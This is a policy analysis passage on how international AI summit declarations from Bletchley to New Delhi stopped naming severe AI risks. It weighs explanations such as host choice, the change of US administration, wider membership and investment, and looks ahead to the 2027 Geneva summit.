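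On 29 September 2026 President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only machines cleverer than people. Reuters reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

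Those steps concern how companies organise themselves, and none names a risk domain. They could still fill a gap, since Stelling and colleagues found that 7 of the 12 companies they studied had left internal audit out of their frameworks. Five of the six companies in the accord had also signed the Seoul commitments, so they have promised one set of governments to define intolerable risks and another to let auditors inspect their controls. An auditor can check the first promise only if the company has defined its thresholds clearly enough to test.

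### What changed when the work moved

Much of the work on severe risks outside the declarations never depended on them. Anthropic and OpenAI published policies in 2023, the British institute began testing models before Seoul, and the EU was already negotiating the AI Act at the time of Bletchley. The 2026 scientific report covers every danger named at Bletchley and Seoul, and the EU code covers the Seoul examples and cyberattacks, but this overlap does not show that governments simply moved severe risks there from the summits.

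This work is more precise than the declarations, and some of it can be enforced. Some frameworks describe an attack in enough detail for a tester to look for it, while the Bletchley governments only expressed concern about cybersecurity. A regulator in Brussels can fine a company, which no summit host could do. Zhang and colleagues see growing convergence on the idea that developers should test for dangerous capabilities and decide on their safeguards in advance. The convergence covers the method and, broadly, the list of dangers, but not yet the level at which a danger becomes intolerable.

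The clearest loss is the shared governmental thresholds. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected regular summits, informed by the scientific report, to coordinate the testing and regulation of frontier models. The report and the tests continued, but the summits stopped coordinating this work. In New Delhi, companies made promises about data on AI use and about testing in neglected languages, but these promises set no new deadline for the missing frameworks.

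Joint statements have limited value. The threshold plan lapsed within nine months although 27 countries and the EU had endorsed it, and another general sentence about biological weapons in the Paris declaration would not have produced a test. But a summit could have asked for the threshold proposals, and it could have asked Mistral and Zhipu for their promised frameworks in front of the governments that had received those promises. National regulators have less reason to ask, because the promises were not made to them.

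Countries without large AI companies or strong regulators lose the most when summit declarations leave out severe risks. Nigeria, for example, endorsed both the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement. If a developer now discovered that its model could help an untrained person spread a disease, EU officials could demand documents about the model, and American officials might be able to delay its release. Nigeria would have no such power over a foreign developer, even though the disease could reach it just as easily. It could also no longer cite a current summit text in which other governments had recognised the danger.

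The problem is wider than Africa. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier AI risks. Yi Zeng, who had chaired a roundtable at Bletchley, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Fewer than 30% of the countries had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and the report found particularly clear gaps in exchanging risk information across borders and holding joint exercises. The assessment used public information, so it may have missed confidential channels between allies, though these would be little help to a government outside the alliance.

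## The four texts compared, and what explains the changes

The table below compares the four main declarations and shows how much the list of dangers shrank, and when. "Danger" means governments connected a subject with risk or harm from AI. "Other mention" means they wrote about it only as an aim, a benefit or a burden to manage.

| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
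|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Danger (as "biotechnology") | Danger | Absent | Absent |
| Chemical weapons | Absent | Danger | Absent | Absent |
| Cyberattack | Danger (as "cybersecurity") | Other mention | Absent | Other mention |
| Disinformation | Danger | Absent | Danger (as "information integrity") | Absent |
| Loss of control | Danger | Danger | Absent | Absent |
| Jobs | Danger | Other mention | Other mention | Other mention |
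| Energy | Other mention | Other mention | Other mention | Other mention |
| Unequal access | Other mention | Other mention | Other mention | Other mention |

Some of these entries are debatable. At Bletchley, governments listed employment among the areas of daily life where AI poses "significant risks". That covers unfair hiring, but they did not mention unemployment. The later mentions of cyberattack concern the security of AI systems, so a strict reader would mark that risk absent. On a looser reading, AI's energy use might count as a danger in Seoul and New Delhi, where governments treated it as a burden.

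None of these choices affects the main pattern. The number of dangers falls from five at Bletchley to three at Seoul, one at Paris and none at New Delhi. Every danger that Seoul's ministers had called severe is missing from the Paris text nine months later. Jobs, energy and unequal access are the only subjects in all four texts. Governments wrote much more about access as the series went on, but they always presented it as something to improve rather than as a harm AI would cause.

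### Counting words

The next table gives the number of uses per thousand words, with the actual number in brackets. Word totals are approximate.

| Text | Words | "Risk" | "Safe" or "safety" | "Harm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 1,135 | 15.9 (18) | 13.2 (15) | 3.5 (4) |
| Seoul ministers | 1,770 | 12.4 (22) | 14.1 (25) | 0 |
| Paris | 800 | 1.3 (1) | 7.5 (6) | 0 |
| New Delhi | 890 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

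The counts use the copies published by the UK government, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the Prime Minister of Canada and India's Ministry of External Affairs. They cover the body of each text, without titles, headings or lists of countries. "Risks" and "risk-based" count as "risk", and "harmful" counts as "harm", but "safeguard" does not count as "safe". Words in the names of summits and institutes also count.

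This rule produces some odd results. One of the 25 uses in Seoul is in the phrase "social safety nets", and another refers to AI protecting people from disasters. The Paris statement is so short that a second "risk" would have doubled its rate. Word counts can show that governments stopped using the language of danger, but not which dangers they had in mind. Bletchley ranks above Seoul for "risk", although the ministers in Seoul described the dangers far more precisely. Seoul's rate is lower partly because the ministers added seven paragraphs on innovation and inclusivity.

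### The host's choice

If the host decides which risks a declaration names, the text should match what the host wanted before the talks. The evidence of what the host wanted has to predate the talks, because wishes inferred from the finished declaration will always match it.

Britain announced in September 2023 that its summit would focus on misuse and loss of control, and the Bletchley Declaration included both. The French government's AI commission largely dismissed frontier risks as hype in March 2024, and the Paris statement left them out. France also changed the summit's name. The first meeting was the AI Safety Summit, but by 22 May 2024 ministers in Seoul were referring to the coming "AI Action Summit in France".

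Britain and South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit, and its statement combines the thresholds and testing Britain wanted with the low-power chips and shared benefits South Korea wanted. The two leaders had publicly agreed on this combination beforehand. The Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* reports that President Yoon and Rishi Sunak published a joint article before the summit promoting "innovation, safety, and inclusivity".

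The lists of endorsers also suggest that the changes came from the hosts. Eighteen countries, including France, India, Japan and Kenya, endorsed all four texts at the time. They accepted a warning of catastrophic harm in 2023 and a declaration without the word "risk" in 2026. Because so many governments were willing to sign either kind of text, whoever wrote the first draft had a lot of freedom.

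The host's wishes explain the New Delhi text less well. India's working groups had "safe" and "inclusion" in their names, and its technology minister had praised thresholds in his foreword to the scientific report. A text that reflected only India's wishes would probably have contained at least a sentence on safety.

British preferences don't explain everything about the first two texts either. Britain had to soften its draft before Bletchley, and the Seoul statement omits cyberattacks, which British officials worried about before and after that summit. A host can choose a declaration's subject more easily than it can control how strongly other governments will word it.

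### The change of American administration

Donald Trump won the US presidential election on 5 November 2024 and took office on 20 January 2025. If his return caused the change, declarations planned before the election should still have focused on severe dangers, and later ones should have left out whatever his officials disliked.

Much of the change came too early for this to explain it. In May 2024 the leaders in Seoul, including the American representative, called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals", according to the Canadian Prime Minister's copy of their declaration. Yoon said in his closing remarks that they had agreed to balance AI's risks against its opportunities, the Asia Business Daily reported. France had working groups on its five tracks from June. The group on governance met for seven months, according to Singh and Verdier, so it probably started by that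 summer.

The French note that set out the summit's three main areas is weaker evidence. It dates from 26 November 2024, after Trump had won the US election, so French officials could have dropped severe risks in anticipation of his presidency. But officials trying to please Trump are unlikely to have kept "inclusive" and "sustainable" in the title.

The American explanation is much more convincing for New Delhi. The declaration omits "safety", "inclusive", "sustainable" and "governance", four words from the Paris statement that American officials had criticised or reportedly opposed. It also omits information integrity, a subject on which Vice-President Vance did not trust governments. No public document shows that Washington asked for any of these omissions. But India knew which words had reportedly led the United States not to sign the Paris statement, and the United States signed the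 New Delhi declaration.

American officials seem to have objected more to shared international rules than to the idea that AI is dangerous. Within four months of the New Delhi summit, the same administration was using export controls to make a company withdraw its most advanced models. A change of president can therefore explain why governments stopped writing jointly about AI's dangers, even if Washington still believed in them.

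### Wider membership

Each additional government might object to part of a text. If wider membership diluted the texts, they should name fewer specific dangers as the number of endorsers grows, and smaller groups should write more precisely than larger ones.

The totals roughly fit this, with 28 countries at Bletchley, 27 in Seoul, 58 in Paris and 90 in New Delhi. The New Delhi text is the vaguest and has the most signatures. But Bletchley and Seoul were almost the same size, so the number of countries cannot explain why Seoul was more precise. The Seoul text, the most specific of the four, is also the only one that China did not endorse. China's absence could have made agreement easier, although it had accepted the wording on misuse and control at Bletchley, and its own safety framework covers biological weapons and loss of control.

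Two smaller meetings are a better test, because Britain hosted or co-hosted both and the same ten countries and the EU took part. On the second day at Bletchley, their leaders met the heads of AI companies and backed government testing of new models, a more definite step than anything in the declaration. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records the outcome and does not list China as a participant. The membership explanation predicts this result, but Britain issued it as a chair's statement, which is easier to make specific than a negotiated text.

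In Seoul, however, a small group of like-minded governments wrote the vaguer text. The leaders of those ten countries and the EU agreed a declaration that named no risk domain. The next day, 27 countries and the EU named chemical and biological weapons.

The new members' priorities also matter. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines 35 speeches, press releases and statements by ten African governments and the African Union, along with national AI strategies. Economic development dominated throughout. The risks governments discussed were mostly disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and disruption to jobs, and they said little about the dangers of increasingly capable frontier systems. The sample is small, and the researchers had to leave out some material because of language.

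These findings make it plausible that wider membership would move attention away from loss of control. But they also suggest that new African members would have welcomed a sentence on disinformation or cyberattacks, so those members' priorities cannot explain why the New Delhi Declaration names neither as a danger.

The timing in New Delhi is another difficulty. The Council of the European Union's copy of the 10 February 2026 draft has almost exactly the final wording but no endorsers yet, so countries that signed later cannot have diluted the text. India may have kept it general from the start so that as many governments as possible would sign.

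### Investment and the technological lead

A government that wants AI companies to build data centres in its country may not want to describe those companies' products as a threat. If competition for investment explains the change, summit texts would drop severe risks when the host has the most investment at stake. Governments with large AI industries would also avoid naming those risks in their own laws.

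Paris and New Delhi fit the first prediction. President Macron promoted €109 billion of private investment at the Paris summit. Vaishnaw called the New Delhi summit a "grand success" that had secured over $250 billion in infrastructure commitments, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration*. Both hosts had good commercial reasons to prefer a text about using AI.

Britain and South Korea also had commercial motives, yet both helped write texts about severe dangers. British officials even saw safety as a way to get people to adopt AI, which gave them a commercial reason to name dangers. The effect of competition depends on whether a host thinks talk of safety reassures investors or frightens them.

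The prediction about laws was wrong. California's legislators named severe risks in a law even though several of the leading AI companies are based there. The EU also kept severe risks in its code of practice while the Commission was promoting European investment. These governments evidently did not think that naming a danger would drive the industry away, or they accepted that it might.

Rising enthusiasm about AI did not lead directly to silence about risks, which weakens the broader argument that opinion became more enthusiastic everywhere and summits followed it. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, analysed 14 texts that influential AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. The texts showed more polarised views after ChatGPT's release and a general increase in the belief that technology is the best answer to complex social problems. But ChatGPT came out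 a year before Bletchley, so executives' enthusiasm was apparently growing while governments were drafting their strongest warning.

Rivalry over the technological lead, as distinct from rivalry over investment, might make governments reluctant to accept limits on their own companies. But it gives them less reason to avoid a non-binding sentence about terrorists and biological weapons, because such a sentence restricts no one. China and the United States were already rivals when they endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

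### Weaker evidence of danger

Governments may have stopped naming severe risks because the evidence for them weakened. If so, we would expect scientists to have become less concerned between 2023 and 2026, and the risks with the best evidence to have stayed in the declarations longest.

Both predictions are wrong. Governments gave their gravest warning at Bletchley, when they had the least evidence. Participants there saw only limited danger in the models of the day. The international scientific report of February 2026 described real cyberattacks that used AI, and companies that could not rule out that their models would help someone develop biological weapons.

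The order in which dangers disappeared doesn't fit either. Cyberattacks that use AI are among the best-documented dangers, but governments stopped naming them after Bletchley. Loss of control, which was much more speculative in 2024, stayed in the Seoul text.

Some officials may still have become less worried, perhaps because the disasters people discussed in 2023 had not happened. The French commission's talk of hype shows that such doubts existed inside a host government. But governments differed, and the British government drew the opposite conclusion from the same period.

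### Why four summits cannot separate the causes

The comparison has a problem that closer reading cannot remove. Most of the possible causes changed at the same time.

| Condition | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain was a host | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| American president | Biden | Biden | Trump | Trump |
| Countries endorsing at the summit or soon after | 28 | 27 | 58 | 90 |
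| Severe risks named | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Severe risks disappeared from the summit texts between Seoul and Paris. In those nine months, Britain stopped hosting, the United States changed presidents, the number of endorsing countries doubled, and governments began to announce AI investments worth hundreds of billions. Each of these changes alone would explain the table equally well.

Separating the explanations would require a summit that broke the pattern, such as a British one with Trump in office or a French one with 28 countries while Biden was president, but neither took place. Statistical methods can't separate them either, because there are more explanations than summits.

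The causes may also depend on one another. India's careful wording makes most sense as a response to the American refusal in Paris, but that refusal mattered because India wanted many endorsers, including the largest AI power. The host, the American administration and the number of members all influenced that wording, so assigning a percentage to each would be meaningless.

Dates are more useful than comparisons between the finished texts, because a cause cannot come after its effect. They show that France had planned a broader summit before the American election and that India's wording was stable before most countries signed. Earlier drafts could reveal more. If a French draft from autumn 2024 mentioned biological weapons, that would suggest somebody removed them during the negotiations. A draft that didn't mention them would strengthen the case that France never meant to include them.

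### The proposal for two tracks

Before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues proposed dividing each summit into two tracks to keep severe risks on the agenda whoever was hosting. They noted that the first summits had benefited from hosts with expertise in the safety of advanced AI, which later hosts might not have to the same degree.

Track 1 would cover the governance of the most advanced AI. Its members would be countries with strong AI industries, research or regulation, and the leading companies would take part, possibly as observers. Track 2 would cover how AI can serve the public interest, with many more countries and an agenda set by the host. If a summit produced a political declaration, governments should concentrate on Track 1.

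The previous, current and next hosts would also plan together as a group of three, or "troika", as successive presidencies of the EU's Council do. They would work from a multi-year plan, which a Track 1 committee would keep up to date. The members would choose each host two years ahead. The right to host would rotate between regions, and countries in each region would bid for it.

This proposal mainly addresses the problem of host choice. If severe risks disappeared because each host could choose its own subject, a shared plan would make that harder. The smaller Track 1 would also reduce any dilution from wider membership. The proposal does much less about American objections, since the United States would be one of only 16 likely members and its refusal would stand out even more than it did in Paris.

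The proposal might not have changed the Paris statement either, because it leaves hosts with final authority over what their summits produce. South Korea and India could have urged France to take up the threshold plan from Seoul. France could still have refused, although its refusal would have been more visible.

Velasco and colleagues accept that a selective group could seem elitist. Their list of likely Track 1 members includes no African or Latin American country, so Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, which endorsed the warnings at both Bletchley and Seoul, would lose their part in writing the next one. Switzerland is also missing. Because only Track 1 members could bid to host, it could not have won the 2027 summit unless the group had admitted it first.

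They also acknowledge that a separate track for advanced AI may create artificial divisions. Disinformation, for example, is both a danger of the most capable models and an everyday problem for countries without AI companies. They still favor the separate track because many international forums already discuss AI in general, but none is dedicated to the most capable systems.

A more basic objection is that governments may not want to host under these conditions. According to the memo, political will matters more than any particular design, and too many rules could prevent a host from adapting the event to its own interests. France, for instance, used its summit to promote open models and French electricity. The freedom to do so helped make hosting attractive, but it also allowed France to leave out severe risks.

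Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, the hosts for 2027 and 2028, have begun some informal coordination. When Switzerland's president, Guy Parmelin, announced the Geneva meeting in February 2026, he said his country looked forward to collaborating with the UAE, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). The two governments have not announced a shared agenda on severe risks.

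### Geneva, 21–22 June 2027

The next summit will take place at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva. On 12 August 2026 the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, chose "Bridging Innovation and Trust" as its theme, as the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports. It appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, to direct the preparations. The summit has two priorities:

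- AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all
- trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI

The second priority brings back the word "safe", but only as a general value. It also concerns how AI is used, while the dangers named in Seoul came from what models can do. The government wants to keep this framework open to new developments, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from the Swiss communications office (BAKOM). Severe risks could therefore still be added to the agenda.

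Swiss officials have been clearer about other concerns. In 2025 the Swiss Federal Council said that hosting the 2027 summit would strengthen the country as a research and innovation hub and draw attention to international law and fundamental rights. According to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*, Parmelin wants commonly accepted global rules and has urged smaller nations to organise so that a few powers do not control AI governance.

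Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as dangers at the UN dialogue in July 2026, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He was speaking for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about forty governments that promotes human rights online, so Switzerland may bring a different list to the summit.

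People consulted in Switzerland wanted practical products, such as audit templates and AI training for public officials, rather than another declaration. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) summarises a roundtable and 52 substantive written submissions, which are not a representative sample. Many of those who wrote in wanted countries to use compatible ways of classifying risks and testing safety, which would help with shared thresholds. However, some people at the roundtable wanted the debate to move beyond "risk rhetoric alone". The main priorities in the summary include open infrastructure, human rights and help for smaller states, but not biological weapons or loss of control.

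Each explanation leads to a different expectation for the Geneva text.

| Explanation | Expected text |
|---|---|
| Host's choice | International law and fundamental rights, perhaps with surveillance and disinformation; weapons and loss of control only if Switzerland takes them up |
| American administration | No "governance", "inclusive" or general language about safety, or no American signature |
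| Wider membership | General wording if about 90 countries endorse it; specific dangers only in a separate text by a smaller group |
| Investment and technological lead | Trust as a condition for adopting AI, alongside investment announcements; few or no named dangers |
| Evidence of danger | More named dangers than in New Delhi, especially cyberattacks and biological weapons |

The Geneva summit could help to separate the host's influence from that of the United States, because the two countries' preferences differ. Switzerland calls the meeting a summit on AI governance and uses the word "safe" in its priorities. If "governance" and "safe" both reach the final text and the United States signs it, American preferences probably mattered less in New Delhi than they appear to have. If both words are in the first Swiss draft but not in the final text, the case for American influence becomes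 stronger.

That test depends on the US position staying the same until June 2027, which is uncertain after its interventions in 2026. An administration that holds back models for security reasons might accept a sentence about biological weapons while rejecting one about global governance.

If about 90 countries endorsed such a sentence, wide membership would seem much less of an obstacle to naming severe risks. The Paris and New Delhi texts would then seem to have left those risks out more because of what the hosts proposed and what they expected Washington to refuse.
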